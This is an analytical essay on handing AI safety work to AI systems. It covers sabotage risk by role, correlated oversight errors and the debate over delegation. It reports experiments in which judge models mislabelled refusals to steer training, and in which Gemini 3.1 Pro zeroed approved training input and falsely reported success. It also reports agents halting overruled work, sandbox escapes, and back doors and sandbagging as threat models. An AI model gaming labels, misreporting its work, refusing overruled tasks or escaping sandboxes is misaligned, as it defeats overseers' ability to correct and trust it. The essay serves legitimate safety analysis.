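The rater, the researcher and the hardener change the target model, the way developers train it or the software around it. The judge's assistant, the auditor and the monitor mostly inform someone else's decision, so they do harm by missing a fault only when one exists. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous and a 5% chance that the auditor would overlook this. If the two are independent, the chance of an unnoticed dangerous release is 0.25%, or one in 400.

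Honest errors and sabotage can look the same, but a saboteur can choose where its errors occur. If an honest AI securing computer systems gets one patch in 100 wrong, the bad patch will probably be somewhere unimportant. A saboteur with the same error rate could put its one bad patch on the server that holds the model weights.

Faults can go unnoticed for a long time even when nobody is hiding them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

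Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. One person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed almost 400 working years. The wider search was possible because the transcripts still existed. A monitor's mistakes are therefore easier to correct than an auditor's, since an auditor leaves no transcript of a test it never ran.

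A safeguard can also be missing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for bioweapon-related requests were off for 11 months of conversations with contractors. A daily test with one forbidden request would have revealed the gap on the first day.

The kind of monitoring a developer needs depends partly on whether it can undo the damage. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats reversible threats, irreversible threats and diffuse sandbagging separately. In diffuse sandbagging, an AI system makes slightly too little effort on many tasks. Late alarms can deal with reversible threats, and blocking can deal with irreversible ones, but neither suits diffuse sandbagging, because no single action is clearly wrong.

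### Two different orders

The next table ranks the roles by how easily people can check the work, then by how much harm undetected sabotage could do. The researcher appears twice, once with a reliable score and once without, because the score makes so much difference. These are rough judgements, and neighbouring entries could reasonably change places.

| Rank | Easiest to hardest to check | Most to least harm from sabotage |
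|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardener | Hardener |
| 2 | Researcher with a reliable score | Researcher without a reliable score |
| 3 | Judge's assistant | Auditor |
| 4 | Monitor | Monitor |
| 5 | Rater | Rater |
| 6 | Auditor | Researcher with a reliable score |
| 7 | Researcher without a reliable score | Judge's assistant |

How easily people can check a role's work depends mainly on whether they can rerun something. An engineer can repeat an attack on patched software, and a researcher can retrain a model with new random seeds. A person can compare a critique with the work it criticises. Ratings are harder to check, because people disagree about which answer is better and may share the rater's bias. An auditor's work is harder still to check, because its most serious mistakes are the situations it left out.

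A role can do more harm when the effects of its work spread further. A hardener could leave a hidden opening that lets someone alter the training data, copy the weights and switch off the monitors. A wrong safety assessment could mislead a developer about a whole model, and perhaps about the successors that the model helps to assess. A rater influences one model's training, and an auditor may still notice the result. A researcher with a score usually supplies a fix for one known fault, and a judge's assistant affects only the decisions of people who read its comments.

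Roles that are easy to check are not always low in possible harm, so a developer can't simply automate the easiest ones first. The judge's assistant fits the rule that easier checking means less possible harm fairly well, but the hardener ranks high in both. The hardener's rank for ease of checking also covers only the patches it submits, not flaws it finds and doesn't report.

### What sabotage would look like

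A rater or judge model could sabotage training by giving wrong ratings only on cases relevant to its goals. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which judge models did something close to this. The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because the work supported surveillance of citizens. They had to say whether Sonnet had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

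The researchers told each judge that training would use the transcripts it marked "non-compliant" as examples of what not to do, so an honest label would teach future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and the four other Claude judges did so in 62% to 83%. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusal, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were identical, so the judges were responding to the stated consequence of the label.

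Although many people would sympathise with the refusals, a developer using these labels would have believed it was measuring obedience when the judge was choosing what the next model should value. The errors are also the harmful kind, because they all push in the same direction. If such refusals made up one in 1,000 of the cases to be rated, a random check of 1,000 ratings would contain none of them 37% of the time. A person who picked out the refusals and read 20 of their labels would almost certainly see the problem.

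Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the honest label was "non-compliant" and that they were choosing the other label because of its effect on training. A developer that kept this reasoning could search it for such statements, but would have much less evidence if the judge returned only a label.

An auditor could mislabel its own results in the same way. Lynch and colleagues saw this pattern in Petri's auditor when they asked it to finish an audit with a report and a label. An auditor, a monitor or a judge's assistant could also sabotage its work by leaving out one kind of fault and reporting the rest.

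A researcher could sabotage a project by changing an experiment or making too little effort. In another simulation, Lynch and colleagues had models work as research agents at an AI company on a project to remove a model's capacity for introspection. The agent's manager had overruled its earlier objection to the project. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the approved training input with zeros, which left the target model effectively unchanged, and then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the manager asked directly whether the run had used the approved input.

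Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one run. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although many changed or stopped the experiment and said so. Open interference is still a problem, but the research team knows what happened. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may be unusually likely to produce this behavior in that model. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never hid its interference in these runs could still do so up to 14% of the time.

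Weak effort is harder to tell from lack of ability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's August assessment, describes a test of defences in which several agents had to find training data that would make a model misaligned without human reviewers noticing. One agent stopped and wrote in their shared notes that it felt uneasy about evading safety monitoring. The others read this and stopped too. A human supervisor discovered this three days later, and only because the work was slow. If the agents had worked at half speed and left no written explanation, the supervisor might have blamed the difficulty of the task.

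A hardener could write flawed code, or weaken a check in a way that looks like a tidy-up. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, lists back doors in code, diffuse sandbagging, and deliberately undermining particular safety projects among the ways a model might sabotage the company. A back door is a hidden opening for later use. Unlike slow research, it is a specific thing that a later search could find, though it might look like an ordinary bug.

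### What developers' own risk reports can rule out

Some developers publish an assessment of whether their models would sabotage anything important. Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on sabotage risk, which it defines as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. That definition leaves out lesser faults such as flattery and cheating on software tests, so a low rating doesn't mean that a model rates fairly or does research diligently.

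In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that monitoring and security would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. One of these arguments can fail without a catastrophe, but a single mistake could weaken several of them. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, it may have overestimated both how aligned they are and how well its monitors work. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with sudden changes in abilities as models grow.

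The evidence for one layer can also be narrower than it first appears. Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that attempts to defeat its training monitor had tested one key component, not the whole system.

In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after the incidents in security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The safeguards that normally limit the model's use in hacking were off, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Still, these real incidents led Anthropic to a less favourable rating than the planned tests had supported.

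Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also received a "low" rating. When Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test for this behaviour. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness and leaves something useful outside it. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they misuse what they find much less often than earlier models did. Three measures, used together or separately, reduced reaching outside by up to 96%: telling the model the sandbox's rules, checking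 its actions before they run, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. A 96% reduction would lower a 30% rate to about 1.2%.

The large improvement since Mythos 5 matters for agents with ordinary jobs. But a model that leaves its sandbox in Siren is usually trying to finish its task. A saboteur would try to make the task fail, or succeed with a hidden fault, and could do so without leaving the sandbox. Siren also measures what models do when escape is easy, whereas the AISI test described earlier measures Mythos 5.2's ability to escape undetected.

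Google tests more directly for sabotage of oversight. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Such a test might have a coding agent update a monitor that watches models like itself, giving it a chance to weaken that monitor. In AISI's sabotage tests, the task is research into the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models.

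Such results, like a clean audit, can rule out a model that sabotages openly and often in the situations tested, but not one that sabotages rarely, under an untested condition, or only when it detects no sign of a test. Mythos 5.2 wrote that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Independent reviewers who see only a developer's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover a test result that the report left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the August argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and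 METR changed none of its conclusions.

### When the overseer shares the target's mistakes

Adding another AI checker is an obvious way to catch sabotage or error. How much it helps depends on whether the two checkers miss the same things. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss a fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

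0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

or 5.5%. Of 1,000 faults, 55 would get past both checkers instead of 10. Once one checker has missed a fault, the other now catches it only 45% of the time, although it catches 90% of all faults.

An unrelated checker can therefore be more useful than a better one from the same family. A checker that misses 30% of faults and one that misses 10% would together miss 3% if their misses were independent. Replacing the first with an unrelated checker that misses half of all faults would give a joint miss rate of 5%, still slightly lower than that of the two related checkers.

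The same arithmetic applies to an overseer and its target. A target model and a judge might each get 10% of questions wrong, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, and give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. The judge would then accept 55% of the target's mistakes, which a test of its general accuracy would not reveal.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of such overlap called CAPA. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that would be expected from two independent models with the same accuracy:

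similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of questions with four options would agree on about 65% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, which carry more information than their final choices.

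Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, a wider form of the self-preference seen in AI feedback. Weak-to-strong training also worked better when the teacher and student models had different knowledge. Most worryingly, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the trend. Stronger models fail mainly on the hardest questions, which could make their errors look alike even without a common cause. Either way, an overseer that fails on the same hard questions as the model it checks gives a developer little protection on those questions.

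Goel and colleagues studied models from early 2025 or before, so their figures may not apply to current ones. More recent evidence is less direct and mixed. Kanke found that research agents built on models from different companies sometimes design the same experiments. But in the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, the difference between developers was large. Claude judges mislabelled 62% to 86% of the transcripts, compared with 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6.

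This doesn't show that Claude models are worse judges in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts in which a Claude model had acted on values that other Claude models are likely to share. A set built around the values of GPT models might have produced the opposite ranking. The experiment shows that a judge and a target from the same family can share a preference so strongly that the judge's labels are useless in the cases where that preference matters.

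The danger grows when related models fill several roles. At Anthropic, Claude models help to audit new Claude models and have searched millions of transcripts for Claude's misconduct. Anthropic's August assessment of the risk from Claude included a review by Claude. If a rater, an auditor and a monitor each independently miss 10% of cases of some fault, one case in 1,000 gets past all three, but this rises to one in ten if they are the same model and miss the same cases. In the earlier example, the chance of a dangerous release could rise from 0.25% to as much as 5%, because whatever made the target model dangerous might also make a related model overlook the danger.

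Copies of a model can also influence one another directly. The agents that stopped work after reading one colleague's note presumably already had similar dispositions, but it was through the shared notes that one agent's decision spread to the rest. Separate notes would have contained the spread, though each agent would have had to rediscover what the others had learned.

### What the remedies cost

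Using another developer's model is the most direct way to reduce shared errors. It seems especially valuable for auditors, because their omissions are hard to find. The model need not be the strongest available, as the calculation above shows. But a developer that does this must either give a competitor's system access to its unreleased model or run a model with public weights on its own computers, and it has to pay for the work twice. The two models may still share some mistakes.

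People are less likely to share an AI system's hidden aims, though they may share its biases. Their time is the main cost, so they need to choose what to examine. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitors and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used for a researcher's time, three weeks would cost about $18,000, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

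Larger investigations are harder to do with people alone. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also couldn't question the model involved. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments by outsiders with the same access as employees, and public reports at least every quarter. This would put developers' trade secrets at some risk, and staff would need to spend time helping the assessors.

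Developers can plant faults to measure how often a checker misses something and whether two checkers miss the same things. Suppose a developer plants 200 faults and each of two checkers misses 20. If their misses are independent, about two faults will get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 11 will. A set of 20 faults would be too small to distinguish these cases reliably, since the expected numbers would be 0.2 and 1.1. Someone has to design all 200 faults, make them look natural and remove them afterwards so that none ends up in a real training run. The result covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

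With judge models, developers can also take the easier step of changing the instructions. Lynch and colleagues rewrote theirs to say that a refusal counted as non-compliance even if it was ethical. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of attempts it gave no usable label, mostly because it declined to. When they instead kept the original instructions and added an option to decline, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 4.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was still 26.7%. This approach loses many labels, but a missing label is much less harmful than a wrong one, because the developer can see which cases to give to people.

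None of these remedies works well for research without a reliable score, where neither models nor experts are dependable judges. A developer can still rerun the experiments and ask an agent direct questions about what it changed. This was enough to expose Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simulated project because the manager knew what the approved experiment should contain.

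## How much of this work AI does now, and the dispute over delegating more

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's work on building models, of which safety is a small part, so it does not show how much of the safety work AI does.

### What the 26% measures

Calculating AI's share of research requires dividing research into tasks. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on, to designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. It rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. For Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude models rated the company's work on a scale that Epoch developed. A task that AI leads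 can still involve people. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

Claude models may rate Claude's work too favorably, as some judge models do with their own writing. A constant bias would inflate the figure, but could not by itself explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. AI's share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, its share is 25% when every task counts equally. But if those 15 tasks used to fill 60% of researchers' time, its share by time is 60%.

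The 26% figure is nearly useless for estimating AI's share of safety work. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. If safety also made up 6% of the work, the total would be 26% whether Claude led none of the safety work and 27.7% of everything else, or all of the safety work and 21.3% of everything else.

Safety work used 12% of the computing power in research that AI carried out. So if AI had carried out a quarter of all the research, measured by computing power, it would have accounted for half of the computing power spent on safety. Anthropic calls these percentages conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Computing power is also a poor measure of safety work that needs little of it, such as deciding what a test should measure.

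In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic screens each action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these screening decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. One person spending five minutes on each blocked action would need about ten months to review them all.

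### From more code to faster progress

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. OpenAI also believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

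Running time is a weak measure of output, since an agent can spend eight hours on something that fails. OpenAI therefore had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks with a known outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. These figures cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, not safety work in particular.

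According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that an eightfold increase in its code overstates the gain in productivity, and the median answer in a staff survey was a fourfold gain. METR (2026) gave little weight to another Anthropic staff survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions, and noted that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

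METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Across the three figures, which come from different times and methods, the gain looks smaller the closer the measure comes to the final result.

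METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

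One reason why large gains in coding produce smaller gains overall is that people still do the rest of the work. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, describes the effect. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Making 80% of the work ten times faster would make the whole about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the whole would be only five times faster.

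### Comparing safety with capabilities work

Safety research could also fall behind capabilities research. By the same formula, if AI made 90% of capabilities research and 60% of safety research ten times faster, capabilities research would be 5.3 times faster overall and safety research 2.2 times faster. Nobody knows the real shares, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect a gap of this kind. Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, so it is harder to tell whether automated safety research is making progress.

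Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research. The table lists some that would help with this comparison or with checking whether people can still oversee the work.

| What a company could measure | What it could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on safety and capabilities research tests | Which kind of research models do better | Test scores may not carry over to real projects |
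| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Whether safety teams gain less than other teams | People estimate their own productivity badly |
| Randomised trials with and without AI | The actual speed-up on each kind of task | Much more effort than a survey |
| Use of computing power | How much the company invests in each kind | Some research serves both purposes |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have time to review AI work | Recording it takes some effort |
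| Later checks of work that passed review | How many AI errors reviewers missed | The most effort of all |

In a randomised trial, a company would randomly choose which tasks people do with AI help. If capabilities and safety tasks both averaged ten hours without AI, but capabilities tasks averaged four hours with it and safety tasks eight, AI would make capabilities work 2.5 times as fast and safety work 1.25 times as fast. But the trial would measure time and not correctness, so a safety study that quickly reached the wrong answer would count as a gain.

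For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together. If a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in AI work, the two changes together would be much more worrying than either alone. They call the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". AI could narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and developers can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. AI could also widen it by producing more work to review while leaving fewer people with the hands-on knowledge to spot mistakes.

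### Why Carlsmith wants AI to do safety work

In the essay before the one on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argues that safety work has to use AI labour to keep pace. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the other, developers use sufficiently safe AI systems to improve their safety methods, which lets them use more capable systems safely. The second loop has to outpace the first or slow it down. If AI speeds up capabilities research while people do nearly all the safety research, and nobody restrains capabilities for long, Carlsmith expects models will soon be too capable to control.

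The argument also applies to work other than research on training methods. AI systems could improve forecasts of risk, make computers more secure, or help rival developers negotiate limits and verify that everyone keeps to them.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which models are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. This affects when a slowdown would be most valuable. A six-month delay before the period gives human researchers six more months to work, while the same delay during it also adds six months of work from a very large number of AI researchers. After the period, human researchers would be working with systems that could take over.

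The period when models could transform safety research may be short or may never come. It would also be dangerous, because those models could probably speed up capabilities research too. A plan to move fast now and slow down later also depends on developers actually slowing down. Carlsmith acknowledges that people would have good reason to doubt that they will, and that early pauses might make later ones easier by giving everyone practice.

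### What to delegate first

Some safety researchers have argued since 2025 that developers should immediately delegate whatever safety work models can already do. They distinguish between automating research itself and automating a process that people have designed, such as writing thousands of test questions or trying out different instructions for a monitor. The second kind of automation needs little research judgement. They argue that a developer that delays loses safety progress and then builds its next model without it. They also want developers to set up their testing and monitoring so that each new model can take over the work as soon as it is ready. They expect better models to make most of these preparations obsolete, but think even a few months' head start could matter.

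Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research. This research requires nearly the same abilities as capabilities research, so AI companies will develop them anyway. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt therefore sees more value in collecting training data for it, building tests of conceptual ability and finding ways to get better ideas out of existing models. The main drawback is that better conceptual research could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

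The evidence on research taste gives Cotton-Barratt some support, since models design good experiments for a fixed problem but choose between research proposals with close to chance accuracy. They may be improving at choosing the next step within a project, which is a much narrower decision than choosing the project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

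A model that can run safety experiments will run none unless someone gives it a question and computing power. If safety gets 6% of the computing power, progress may depend more on that share than on how soon models become able to do the research. This is a good reason to delegate routine work now, and it is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's view that efforts to create new abilities should focus on conceptual research.

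### Whether the plan is circular

Sceptics hold that an AI system able to solve alignment would already have to be aligned, because any model strong enough to help much could not otherwise be trusted. On this view, people must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour is useful. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, doubt that even ordinary human researchers can make that progress. They favour a long pause in AI development while people find ways to enhance human intelligence.

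One reply is that a developer doesn't need to trust a worker whose work it can check. This answers the objection for much empirical research but not for conceptual research.

Another reply is that no single model has to solve the whole problem, because each only has to help align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 did this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. But this approach works only if every step does. If each generation had a 1% chance of passing on a serious hidden fault, the chance of at least one in 20 generations would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

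Cotton-Barratt suggests that a model might be able to take part in its own alignment without fully reliable values at the start, as long as it genuinely cares enough about being aligned, and is honest enough with itself, for its changes to move it in the right direction. This requirement is much weaker than solved alignment, but it is hard to be confident that a particular model meets it.

Carlsmith accepts that automated alignment research may not work and that developers may eventually have to give it up, but considers a long global pause so hard to achieve that abandoning AI labour before a serious attempt would be foolish. A sceptic could answer that the attempt might fail without anyone noticing. The dispute then depends largely on whether failures would show up early, while the models are still too weak to do irreversible damage.

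### What a handover would require

In all the delegation described so far, people remain responsible for the conclusions. In a full handover, AI systems would decide which safety problems matter, what work to do on them and when the evidence is good enough. People would no longer review most of the substance of that work.

A reasonable standard for delegating more work is that AI systems be at least as good as the people they would replace at the judgements involved, including those without a score. Perfection is too much to ask, because human researchers make mistakes and a few may be disloyal. Current models don't meet the human standard in the most relevant tests, which are Epoch's trials on its own staff's work and the comparison of research proposals in *TASTE*.

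The developer would also need evidence that the systems don't pursue hidden aims when they believe nobody is checking. Audits provide only limited evidence, because models often recognise tests. Good behaviour would also have to last through months of work, contact with other agents and the training of successors. Testing each agent separately might miss a change that spreads between agents, as one did through the shared notes of Anthropic's agents.

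A long record of correct safety assessments would be persuasive but slow to build. If people checked 300 independent assessments and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A company that made ten major assessments a year would need 30 years. The company would have to use substitutes, such as older models whose faults have since been discovered or models with planted flaws, and then show that success on these carries over to new models.

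A handover could also happen without anyone deciding on it. If agents make 1,000 recommendations a week and one person has 40 hours to review them, that person has 2.4 minutes for each. The reviewer may approve every recommendation while the agents in effect make the decisions. Some might still prefer this to slower safety work, especially if capabilities research continued at full speed. The developer would at least need staff who could resume the work and a tested way to stop the agents.

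### What people keep, and who checks them

OpenAI reports that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. These choices include the aims and measures that agents then try to satisfy, so a mistake in them affects everything the agents do. People also have less control over release if AI systems have gathered and summarised all the evidence, because they can refuse to release a model but may not learn of a reason to do so.

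Outside assessors can check both the evidence and the people who use it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

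Charnock and colleagues compare such arrangements to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and food production. They want assessors to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. In their proposal, assessors should get any further information they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse, and should state whether redactions affect their conclusions. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if other measures fail. Without such a route, an assessor who found a dangerous fault could have no way to make the company act on it.

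A new model can start helping to build its successor as soon as it works, but assessing it takes time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait covers only that research, so safety teams could in principle use the model sooner. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and its earlier attempt to defeat some of the company's monitors took three. Both took more than 14 days but less than 90. No fixed wait would expose a fault that appears only after longer use, or one that a model hides during testing.

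A limit could instead depend on progress in safety. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures and argues that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more capable without approaching the limit.

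Restricting one model also doesn't stop a company's other research. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes deciding in advance where such resources should go. Policymakers would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources to making automated research safer, making society more resilient, or spreading the uses of existing AI. This would direct some of the freed computing power to safety, but only if people could agree that a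 company had crossed a threshold. Such agreement could be difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
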